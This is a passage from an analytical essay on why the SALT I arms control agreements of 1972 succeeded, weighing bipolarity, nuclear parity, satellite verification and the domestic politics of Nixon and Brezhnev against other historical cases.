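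The proviso about a first strike matters, however, because accurate missiles with several warheads each might let the side with more of them destroy the other's silos, and then numbers would count again. During the debate on the Interim Agreement, James Allen, a Democratic senator from Alabama, said that the agreement was redundant if both sides already had enough weapons for assured destruction. This goes too far, since a limit can save money even if it makes nobody safer. But the less a rival's extra missiles matter, the less a government should be willing to give up to stop them.

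### The Senate's demand for equal numbers

Politicians can endorse sufficiency without having to act on it, so their reaction to a deal that gives the other side more is a better measure of *r*. The Interim Agreement appeared to be such a deal, because it froze a Soviet lead in missile launchers. Nixon submitted it to both houses of Congress, and Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state who distrusted the agreement, proposed an amendment to the resolution approving it. Under the amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (1972), Congress would ask the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet Union's, and would call for a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernisation.

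Jackson argued that the American lead in MIRVs was temporary, while a long-term treaty would make the Soviet advantage in numbers and throw-weight (the payload a missile can carry) permanent. He pointed out that the ABM Treaty already gave each side the same number of sites and interceptors, and said that Moscow had insisted on this equality. He did not want American aircraft in Europe counted when the two sides' forces were compared.

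J. William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat who led the opposition to Jackson, offered a substitute that called for further talks on the basis of "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking account of quality as well as quantity. Fulbright said that the United States had more strategic weapons overall, and he used Nixon's definition of sufficiency as enough force to deter an attack. Edmund Muskie of Maine said that the strategic balance was not so sensitive that it required mathematical precision in any one component. He warned that insisting on such precision would either wreck the talks or lead both sides to build up to parity in every kind of weapon.

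The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). The House accepted the Senate's version of the resolution by 308 to 4 on 25 September (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*). The resolution also endorsed a passage from the Moscow summit declaration saying that seeking unilateral advantage was inconsistent with avoiding confrontation (U.S. Congress, 1972).

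These votes suggest that *r* was well above zero, since a majority of senators cared about the margin in missile numbers even though the United States was ahead in warheads and bombers. But *r* was not high enough to stop the agreement. Congress approved an unequal freeze, and only two senators voted against the 1972 accords, according to Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). A five-year freeze that the United States could replace or abandon was evidently easier to accept than permanent inequality would have been.

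The vote for the amendment is only a rough measure of concern about relative gains, because senators could support it without caring much about them. The amendment also mentions the survivability of the American deterrent, so a senator worried only about a first strike could have voted for it. Krepon thinks Jackson wanted to give American negotiators more leverage in the next round and to set the standard for judging the result. The White House supported the amendment, but its press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, refused to endorse Jackson's view that forces in Europe should not count. An editorial in the Baltimore Sun, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), described the administration as trying to mollify hardline critics. Both camps also said they wanted equality, and Alan Cranston of California, who had just returned from Moscow, thought the real disagreement was about how to measure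 it.

Private records would be better evidence. They would point to a high *r* if they showed that either government rejected a limit because the other side would come out ahead, even though the limit left that government's retaliatory force safe. The Soviet Union also sought compensation, and in SALT II it again raised the issue of American aircraft based near its territory. This is hard to interpret, because those aircraft could reach Soviet targets, so Moscow had reason to worry about them however the totals compared.

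The next round of talks gave Jackson the kind of ceiling he had asked for. In November 1974 Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, met Brezhnev at Vladivostok, and they agreed on a framework for SALT II that allowed each side 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles. A commentary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls this a major breakthrough after a period when the two sides had been far apart. Equal ceilings make relative gains easier to accept, because neither government has to defend a smaller number at home. But if the two forces differ in size, either the larger side has to cut or the ceiling has to be high enough to let the smaller side build more, which was part of what Muskie had feared.

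## The case that equal arsenals and countable weapons mattered more

The United States and the Soviet Union were the only two superpowers in both 1950 and 1972. By 1972, however, each was vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, their arsenals were roughly equal, and their satellites could count missile silos. Some scholars think these changes made SALT possible and mattered more than the number of powers.

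### Weber's two custodians

The political scientist Steve Weber made an ambitious version of this argument in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990). He agreed with realists such as Waltz that the discovery of nuclear weapons did not by itself change the structure of international politics. He thought the structure changed in the 1960s, when both superpowers deployed large numbers of weapons on sophisticated missiles and submarines. A force that could survive an attack and retaliate arguably protected a country better than any conventional army ever had.

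In Weber's view, this gave the superpowers a function no other state had, which he called "joint custodianship" of the international system. He thought Washington and Moscow had begun to specialise, and that détente, the relaxation of tension in the early 1970s, was the result. Waltz, by contrast, held that great powers can do more than small ones but do not specialise, since every state has to look after itself.

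The argument's main strength is that it explains the timing. Bipolarity and the bomb both date from the 1940s, whereas secure retaliatory forces date from the 1960s. Weber also considered whether the Cuban missile crisis had simply frightened leaders into cooperating. He accepted that the crisis probably helped produce the 1963 test ban, but pointed out that the much broader détente of the 1970s followed several years of relative calm.

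Weber explained détente's limits by arguing that Soviet and American leaders did not always adjust to the new situation in the same way. Soviet leaders called the Basic Principles, a declaration on relations that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow in 1972, the most important achievement of the period, and seldom spoke of the ABM Treaty that way. American leaders did the reverse. He thought Washington had never accepted the Soviet Union as a full political equal, and his main example is Kissinger's success in keeping Moscow out of Middle East diplomacy after the 1973 war.

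Weber predicted that a new détente in the 1990s would go further than the old one. The START Treaty followed in July 1991, but the Soviet Union dissolved five months later, before anyone could properly test the prediction.

### Why Moscow accepted a freeze

A freeze preserves whatever lead exists on the day it starts. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union was behind and would have had to stay there, and it also objected to the inspections. In 1972 it signed a freeze on missile launchers that required no inspections. By then Moscow had caught up in missile numbers, which helps explain why it accepted a freeze. Washington had stopped insisting on inspectors, partly because it could count launchers by satellite.

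Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued in the early 1980s that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union with a first strike as late as 1963, and that Moscow should never be that vulnerable again. Weber found that scores of major speeches between 1967 and the mid-1970s credited Soviet military strength with making American foreign policy more realistic. These speeches were partly propaganda, but they suggest that Moscow thought it could now negotiate as an equal.

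Soviet policy on missile defence changed over the same years. In 1967, McNamara's case against missile defences bemused Kosygin. By 1970, the Soviet Union had stopped building the Moscow system at 64 launchers, well short of what American intelligence thought it had planned, and its leaders were interested in a complete ban. One plausible reason is that a country with a small missile force may see its own defences as a way to survive, but has more to fear from its rival's defences once its force is large.

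The American motive for a freeze also changed, from keeping a lead to stopping the Soviet Union, which was still building launchers when the United States was not.

The two forces had different strengths, though, and "parity" in 1972 was a judgement that the American advantages, which the Department of Defense's official history lists as warheads, MIRVs and accuracy, roughly offset the Soviet lead in launchers. Such a judgement can change quickly. Five years later, *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, warned that the Soviet Union was again in danger of falling behind, because the United States was about to introduce a new weapon that the Soviets could not readily match.

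Weber's argument requires mutual vulnerability but not equal numbers. If security were all that mattered, Moscow could have accepted a freeze as soon as enough of its missiles could survive an attack, even if it still had fewer than the United States. The Soviet speeches and the Senate's vote for Jackson's amendment suggest that both sides also cared about equality for its own sake. We can't easily tell whether security or equality mattered more to Moscow, because the same build-up gave it a secure retaliatory force and roughly equal numbers within a few years of each other.

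### Why SALT counted launchers

From 1946 to 1970, American negotiators insisted that arms limits required some on-site inspection. Soviet negotiators usually replied that inspection was an excuse for espionage. Reconnaissance satellites offered a way around this disagreement.

American satellites of the 1960s photographed the Soviet Union and returned the film to Earth in capsules. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how two types worked together. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, covered huge areas in coarse detail and found the targets. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, took close-up pictures of a few of them. ICBM silos suited this method because they are large, slow to build and immobile. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to declare that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have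 photographed them.

Washington took several years to act on this ability. According to Perry, some American arms control officials argued as early as 1965 that satellites could verify limits on launchers without inspectors. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, suggested this publicly in October 1967, and the Johnson administration was privately willing to accept it after July 1968. But the official American position did not change until 1970, when Moscow ruled out inspection.

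By then the negotiations and the satellites depended on each other. In 1969, to save money, the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a new satellite that would combine CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's detail. Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped to plan for SALT, showed that the American proposals assumed HEXAGON's photographs would be available, and the White House restored the programme. The first HEXAGON flew in June 1971. Officers at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, worried that the negotiators expected too much of the satellites.

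A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Perry called the ability of satellites and similar means to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar single-warhead one "nonexistent". The Interim Agreement therefore capped launchers, which each side could count.

Another option was to ban MIRV tests, since a missile releasing several warheads in flight is easier to observe than one sitting in a silo. But American reconnaissance satellites also released several objects, because each carried two film capsules and the planned HEXAGON would carry four. In late 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office reported that his staff could not write a definition that banned MIRV tests without also affecting the satellites. Film capsules usually slow down much higher in the atmosphere than warheads, but a country could test warheads of many shapes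 and weights. One of his officers worried that Congress would never pay for secret American tests, while the Soviet government could conduct its own.

The United States proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs, which it considered the easiest activities to verify. The Soviet Union proposed limits on production and deployment but would not accept the inspectors needed to check factories, according to the *Special SALT BriefNotes*. The two sides never agreed, and SALT I did not limit MIRVs. This fits the view that verification determined what SALT covered but doesn't prove it, because a government that wanted to keep its MIRVs could also have proposed terms it expected the other side to refuse.

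Satellite counts also depend partly on what the other side is willing to show. Perry cites a report that Moscow later agreed to display MIRV-handling equipment beside the silos where it was installing MIRVed SS-18s. Other weapons were harder to verify because mobile missiles can be hidden, and about 15 to 20 centimetres of extra fuselage for fuel could double the range of a 650-mile cruise missile. Verification became harder in the 1970s even though there were still only two superpowers.

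### Why inspectors can't always solve the problem

Inspectors could check limits that satellites can't, but governments often refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they refuse because monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal where a country is weak, which would help its rival win an arms race or a war.

They model two states. One can build a new weapon in secret, and the other can offer it a better settlement in return for holding back. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. The programme costs *k*, and the weapon would be worth *G* to the cheater, compared with its position if the agreement collapsed. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and δ is again the weight they put on the future. With the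 notation slightly simplified, an agreement without inspectors is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, since the cheater forfeits its reward if the weapon appears or the rival discovers the programme first. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. The rival can offer a reward of at most *S*.

To illustrate with invented numbers how much the type of weapon matters, let δ = 0.95, *S* = 5, *G* = 12 and *k* = 0.1. If the weapon is slow to build, so that λ = 0.05, the rival needs only about a 5 percent chance of detecting the programme in each period. If a country can build it four times as fast, so that λ = 0.2, the rival needs about a 32 percent chance. Silos are more like the slow case, and something a country could assemble in an ordinary workshop is more like the fast one.

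Suppose spies and satellites give a 20 percent chance of detection. That is enough for a limit on the slow weapon, but a limit on the fast one would need inspectors to raise the chance to 32 percent. The same inspectors might learn where the country keeps its other weapons, or how few it has. If they learned enough to make attacking or outbuilding the country more attractive than keeping the agreement, the country would refuse to admit them, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

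Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspection revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation would start the same arms race that would have happened without an agreement, so neither side would lose anything by signing. They conclude that fear of cheating alone does not explain why arms control is rare, because a country could always prove it was not cheating if doing so were safe.

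### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on cases that varied in period, weapon and type of government. For each case, they used documents and histories to ask whether officials thought they could detect cheating without inspectors, and whether officials thought inspections would expose important secrets.

| Case | Could rivals check without inspectors? | Would inspectors expose too much? | Result |
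|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Not needed | Limits |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No | Yes | No limits |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No lasting deal |
| Nuclear freeze, 1964 | No | Yes | No limits |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Not needed | Limits |
| INF talks, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No limits |
| INF talks, 1985–87 | No | Much less, after new procedures | INF Treaty |

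The naval case is the closest parallel to SALT. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty saw no need for formal inspections to count them. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because a government could call up conscripts or convert civilian aircraft. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in Germany after the First World War, but Britain did not want inspectors at home. It feared that they would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to help defend it.

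In Iraq, inspectors needed access to palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, and to the office responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. So he had a reason to obstruct inspectors even though, by 1996, Iraq had suspended the programmes they were looking for.

The INF talks are a useful case because the weapons stayed roughly the same while the inspection plans changed. The United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed permanent monitoring at a single plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. But the Soviet leadership also changed its mind about how much harm inspectors could do, and decided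 that its generals were mostly hiding their own incompetence. The talks depended on how leaders saw the trade-off between verification and secrecy, and new leaders could see it differently.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different results of the 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I to better satellites. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by the time it signed SALT I, which removed its other objection. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of satellites. CORONA and GAMBIT were already flying in 1964, so the relevant change was in how much of the Soviet Union they covered and how far officials trusted the results.

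Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so their results don't show how often the trade-off prevents an agreement. They calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all that spending. A government that doesn't want an agreement can also cite the risk of espionage as an excuse, and the documents may not make clear which motive came first.

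Other scholars think politics comes first. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that we need to ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, go further, arguing that preventing nuclear war requires governments to focus more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons. Coe and Vaynman respond to similar arguments by saying that hawks can block a treaty at home only because the other side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy them. That explains opposition from a senator whose real worry is cheating, but not from one who thinks the country would be safer without any limit.

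### Rival explanation or further condition?

Changes in weapons and satellites can explain the date of SALT I. Bipolarity can't, because it never changed, but it could still have been necessary for the treaty. The two explanations compete only if three or four powers with the same weapons would have agreed just as easily.

Weber's theory doesn't settle this, because its custodians are the two superpowers. Bipolarity may also have helped create the condition that Weber credits. The superpowers had two large, secure arsenals partly because no other country could afford to compete with them. Weber noted that worries about allies' relative gains shrink when power is concentrated in two states and neither side's allies are likely to defect. So the weapons look more like an additional condition than a replacement for Waltz's argument.

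Coe and Vaynman's theory is a better candidate for a rival explanation. Their model has only two states, but silos can be photographed no matter how many countries have them. Several great powers signed the interwar naval treaties, which limited ships that everyone could count. Inspection may be harder with several powers, since a country that opens its bases to one rival has to worry that the information will reach another.

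The answer also depends on whether parity or mutual vulnerability mattered more. Three countries can each have enough weapons that would survive an attack to retaliate against the others, so mutual vulnerability doesn't require a two-power world. Parity is much harder to arrange among three. If each has 1,000 launchers, each faces 2,000 if the other two combine. If one country insists on having as many as both rivals combined, neither rival can be its equal.

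## The case that domestic politics and the pursuit of advantage drove the talks

By 1970 the two missile forces were close in size and satellites could count them, yet the talks were stuck. Moscow wanted to limit missile defences, and Washington could not accept Moscow's demands on offensive missiles. Some historians think political needs did much to break the deadlock. Nixon wanted an achievement to show voters before the 1972 election, and Brezhnev wanted the world to treat the Soviet Union as an equal. Officials also hoped that the right agreement would limit the other side more than their own.

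### Vietnam and the Safeguard vote

Nixon had promised in 1968 to end the Vietnam War honourably and restore American strategic superiority. He and Kissinger first planned to use the prospect of arms talks to get Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam. But during 1969, according to Cameron, opposition to the war grew into a revolt against the whole military effort to contain communism. One of its first targets was Safeguard, the ABM system that Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had proposed in March, with a dozen sites across the country.

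The Senate voted on Safeguard on 6 August 1969. John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, and Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, had proposed to allow research but forbid deployment. They needed the vote of Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican who opposed spending any money on Safeguard, so they backed her new amendment to end all work on it while allowing research on other missile defences. The vote was 50–50, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*. Time's *MOVING AHEAD, NIXON STYLE* pointed out that the tie was enough to defeat the amendment, though historians often write that Vice President Spiro Agnew saved Safeguard by breaking it. Agnew's vote only made the result 50–51. Cooper and Hart's own amendment lost by 49 to 51, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

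Some of Nixon's supporters had doubts about Safeguard itself. In the Congressional Record (1969), Harry Byrd of Virginia said he had resolved his doubts in favour of defence, partly because Nixon was convinced that Safeguard would strengthen his position in arms talks. Gale McGee, a liberal Democrat from Wyoming, said that if he were still a professor he would probably be crusading against it, but he wanted to protect the president's options. One more vote for Smith's amendment would have removed Safeguard from the Senate's bill.

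The narrow margin showed Nixon how hard it would be to get Congress to approve new nuclear weapons. If Moscow kept building and he could not respond, only an agreement could keep the gap from widening.

### How Congress changed the American offer

The vote also changed what American negotiators asked for, as John Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. At first they insisted that any agreement allow all 12 Safeguard sites. By the autumn of 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not pay for them, and they began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved for the United States. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites on each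 side, and Moscow accepted the idea at once.

Safeguard's prospects in the Senate then improved. On 12 August 1970 the Senate rejected, by 52 to 47, an attempt to remove $322.2 million for additional Safeguard sites (Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*). A White House diary held by the Nixon Library (1970) describes the result as better than expected. Laird and Packard now thought Congress might pay for four sites, and in 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The negotiators later reduced the demand to two for one, while Moscow insisted on equality. The Pentagon's next idea was to put several short-range interceptors beside every American missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow system. Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

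The Pentagon favoured tighter limits when it expected Congress to refuse money and looser ones when it expected Congress to provide it. This is some of the best evidence that domestic politics mattered, because neither the argument that defences provoke arms races nor the number of great powers changed in those two years.

### The framework of 20 May 1971

By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his foreign policy. Bombing, operations in Cambodia and a secret nuclear alert had not ended the war in Vietnam, and his overtures to China had not yet produced results. Cameron thinks the White House sped up the arms talks because it needed a breakthrough on at least one issue.

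Kissinger worked through a private channel with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, without telling the secretary of state or the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered to accept an ABM agreement if Moscow would stop starting new ICBM launchers while the two sides negotiated limits on offensive weapons. In February Dobrynin reported that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed in principle, and in late April Moscow accepted the outline. On 20 May Nixon read a joint statement on television saying that the two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons.

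The tapes that Garrity and Mahan studied show how closely Nixon followed the politics of the talks. He often mentioned the credit Kennedy had received for the test ban, which he and Kissinger thought had little strategic value. He wanted to blunt criticism from Edmund Muskie, his probable opponent in 1972, who was saying that the talks were making no progress. He worried that Smith or the State Department would get the credit. The day before the broadcast, the Senate voted on a proposal to halve the number of American troops in Europe, which Nixon strongly opposed. He did not tell senators about the coming announcement, even though the news might have helped him defeat the proposal, apparently because he wanted to keep the announcement's dramatic effect.

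Agreeing on what the statement meant took another year. It did not say whether negotiators should discuss the two kinds of weapon in parallel or one after the other, or whether the freeze covered submarines. Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), by Michael Krepon, quotes a March 1972 conversation about submarine missiles. Nixon asked whether they wanted these missiles in the agreement, and Kissinger replied that he didn't think so but did not see how they could go against the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The Interim Agreement included them. On this point, the American military's support seems to have mattered more to Kissinger than the merits of the limit.

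*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's delegate to the talks, goes further and says Nixon and Kissinger did not care about the details as long as they had a deal before the election. This is close to the view of Nitze himself, an unhappy delegate whom Kissinger had bypassed. The claim is too strong, because Nixon could probably have had a treaty sooner by accepting Moscow's December 1970 offer to settle missile defences first, and he refused it throughout. His refusal may have been partly political too, since he expected the country to turn sharply to the right if the Soviet Union seemed to be gaining superiority. But he had wanted to stop the Soviet build-up since 1969, well before the campaign.

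Nixon defended the agreements in public but had doubts about them in private. After the Moscow summit he told Congress that they made both countries safer by limiting a wasteful and dangerous arms race. A few weeks before signing, he had privately wondered whether Americans "give a damn anymore" and said no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. He shared many of his critics' doubts about the terms but thought he could not get better ones while the Soviet Union was still building missiles and Congress was resisting American programmes.

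### What Brezhnev wanted

Historians have much less direct evidence about Moscow. Cameron quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks Soviet leaders wanted to turn their growing military power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige". Weber's finding that they praised the Basic Principles more than the ABM Treaty fits this view, and so does their insistence on equal numbers of ABM sites. But a government that cared only about security would also have refused to let its rival have four sites to its one.

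Brezhnev's position at home may have affected the timing. Dobrynin blamed the slow progress in early 1971 on preparations for the Communist Party congress, which ended on 9 April. Brezhnev emerged from it as the leading figure in Moscow and spoke in a conciliatory tone about the West. The Soviets accepted the American outline about two weeks later. However, Dobrynin may have been using the congress as an excuse to wait for a better offer.

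The cost of the arms race is harder to assess as a motive. Nixon guessed that Soviet generals opposed arms control while civilian leaders favoured it because of the country's economic difficulties and its quarrel with China. Nitze, by contrast, believed that Soviet leaders did not suffer politically for choosing weapons over consumer goods. Soviet behaviour after 1972 supports Nitze on offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union went on to deploy larger ones. Cost is a more plausible motive for the ABM Treaty. An unlimited race in missile defence would have been expensive, and it would have depended on electronics and computers, which Laird and Packard considered an American strength.

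### Competing through arms control

Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control. Some people want disarmament, because they blame war on arms industries and the military culture around them. Others want stability, and try to limit weapons that reward striking first. A third group wants advantage, because they think some states are more likely than others to start wars, so peace depends on keeping the peaceful states stronger. They want agreements that limit the weapons in which the rival is ahead and leave room to compete where their own side is ahead.

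Maurer describes several reasons the rival might sign such an agreement. Its government might be deceived, or its leader might be weak at home and need a success. The two sides might also expect the future to turn out differently, or gain different things. In 1922, for example, the United States got a 10 to 6 advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage, while Japan got an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific.

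SALT I can be read as an exchange of this kind:

| Area of competition | Who was ahead in 1972 | What SALT I did |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Soviet Union, which was still building | Five-year freeze or ceiling |
| ABM technology | United States, in Laird and Packard's view | Two sites each, no nationwide defence |
| Warheads and MIRVs | United States | No limit |
| New bombers and submarine missiles | United States, which was developing the B-1 and Trident | No limit on new types |

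Each government mainly wanted to limit the other's weapons that it feared most, and linking limits on launchers to limits on missile defences gave each side part of what it wanted.

The administration expected to keep its lead in warheads, with about 3,200 MIRVs when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. It also continued studies for the B-1 bomber, the Trident submarine missile and a new ICBM, the MX. Laird insisted that these programmes were essential to American promises to defend allies, and they helped Nixon win over conservatives and the Pentagon. Cameron reports Maurer's view that the combination of arms limits and new weapons greatly weakened the post-Vietnam opposition to nuclear weapons, capped Soviet offensive forces and shifted the arms race to technology, where the United States was strong.

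The ABM Treaty also left room for later competition, since each side could still test ABM components at agreed ranges and research new kinds of defence. Officials who wanted a lasting ban got one, while Laird and Packard expected American technology to improve until a future Congress was willing to pay for a full system. They and Kissinger's staff also insisted on a clause letting either side withdraw, which Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary.

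This is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted an advantage, but weaker evidence that the White House had a plan to redirect the race. In 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve equality at worst and an American edge at best. In July 1970, however, he predicted that a limited agreement would increase pressure to cut back MIRVs and would help shift spending from military to civilian programmes. Krepon notes that this forecast proved entirely wrong, but if Kissinger expected an agreement to slow American weapons programmes, he can't have chosen it to speed them up.

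The advantage was also short-lived. As Nitze had warned in 1969, the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on bigger missiles than America's. By 1975 it had deployed the SS-18, which he thought could destroy American missile silos in a first strike.

### Why two signatures were enough

These motives explain the timing of the talks well. The Vietnam backlash, the Safeguard votes and the 1972 election all fell within a few years, while the world had been bipolar since the 1940s. But they do not explain why an agreement between two governments was enough. Nixon could present a treaty with Brezhnev as a step towards peace because no other rival had a comparable arsenal. If a third country had been building missiles as fast as the Soviet Union, Safeguard's supporters could have asked why the United States should accept limits that did not apply to that country.

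Public hostility to military spending did not by itself require a treaty, since Nixon could have cut back on his own. Cameron's account of trouble inside each bloc helps explain why he sought one. Nixon feared that allies would stop trusting American protection if he built less while Moscow kept building, so he needed the Soviet Union to stop too. Lyndon Johnson had faced a similar problem. According to Maurer, Johnson wanted to avoid the cost of an ABM race but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. On this reading, domestic politics created the pressure for restraint, and the two-power rivalry meant that the Soviet Union was the country that had to join in.

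The reply is convincing for Washington but much less so for Moscow, where the evidence is thin. It also makes domestic politics and bipolarity parts of one explanation, so we can't tell from SALT I whether Nixon would have reached the same result with two rivals instead of one.

### What this view predicts

If this view is right, agreements should come when voters or legislators are tired of paying for weapons, and when an election or leadership struggle makes a success valuable. They should be less durable once the pressure eases. According to Krepon, a significant domestic backlash against SALT came only two years after Congress approved the agreements almost unanimously.

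This explanation also predicts that agreements are easier when the two sides have different strengths, because rivals with identical strengths would have little to exchange. That differs from the prediction that equal arsenals lead to agreement, but both can be true if the forces are roughly equal overall and different in composition, as they were in 1972.

If this view is right, once they sign an agreement, both sides should put more effort into whatever it leaves out. They did so after 1972, the United States with MIRVs and the Soviet Union with larger missiles. Lower spending on all strategic weapons after an agreement would count against this view, as would a government keeping to a limit after gaining a clear lead in the limited weapon. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, confident again in American technology, explored how broadly it could interpret the ABM Treaty to allow its Strategic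 Defense Initiative, an advanced missile defence programme. The United States left the treaty in 2002, using the withdrawal clause that officials in Nixon's administration had insisted on 30 years earlier.

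## Arms control successes and failures under different numbers of powers

In 1972 there were two dominant powers, their arsenals were roughly equal, satellites could count missile silos, and both leaders wanted a deal, so all four explanations fit SALT I. To tell them apart, we need cases where only some of these conditions held. During the Cold War the number of powers stayed at two, while arms control sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In 1922, in 2010 and in South Asia, the number of powers was different or is open to dispute.

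The table counts great powers by overall strength, as Waltz did, not by nuclear arsenals. Parity means parity in the weapons under discussion. The column on checking shows whether each side could expect to catch serious cheating by means that both accepted. The political push is strong if leaders on all the main sides had pressing reasons to want a limit. This last column is the least reliable, because it is tempting to infer a strong push from a signed treaty.

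| Case | Great powers | Parity | Able to check? | Political push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two, arguably | No | No | Weak in Moscow | No agreement |
| Disarmament talks, 1950s | Two | No | No | Weak | No limits on the superpowers' forces |
| SALT I, 1972 | Two | Roughly | Yes, for launchers | Strong | Limits |
| SALT II, 1979 | Two | Yes | Mostly | Strong, then collapsed | Signed, never in force |
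| Geneva missile talks, 1983 | Two | Overall, but not in Europe | No | Mixed | Soviet walkout |
| START I, 1991 | Two, arguably one | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Strong | Limits and deep cuts |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five | Only within pairs (US and Britain, France and Italy) | Yes, for large ships | Strong | Limits until 1936 |
| New START, 2010 | One | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Strong | Limits |
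| India and Pakistan, since 1998 | Disputed | Roughly | No | Weak | Risk-reduction measures only |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Baruch also wanted penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. An earlier American draft had left penalties out to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, according to the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI).

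Moscow objected to the order of these steps because the Soviet Union would have had to accept controls and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The commission approved its report by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

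Documents behind the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* make it less clear that the plan failed because the Soviets refused inspection. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. He may only have wanted a better public position, since he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union on the commission, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

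The number of powers in 1946 is also debatable. Britain still had a large empire, and only the United States had nuclear weapons. A defender of bipolarity can reasonably say that this was not yet the kind of two-power world Waltz described. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore better evidence about parity than about bipolarity, because a nuclear monopolist and a country racing to catch up had very little to exchange.

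### The talks of the 1950s

By the 1950s there were clearly two main powers, but they still agreed no limits on their own forces despite years of disarmament talks at the United Nations. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. In a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman cite, the CIA had likewise recommended restricting inspections to protect American secrets, though it accepted that only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. In 1959 Soviet officials, proposing general disarmament, also said that inspections were necessary but would expose information harmful to security.

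For several years the main forum for the talks was a subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The central dispute, over inspection, was between Washington and Moscow, and removing the other three governments would not have resolved it. Still, it is hard to rule out that the talks failed because five governments took part.

The 1950s also produced some agreement. In December 1959 twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and lets each party's observers inspect any part of it. Nobody kept important military secrets in Antarctica, so inspectors could do little harm there. The number of powers does not easily explain why the same two governments accepted inspection in Antarctica but resisted it elsewhere.

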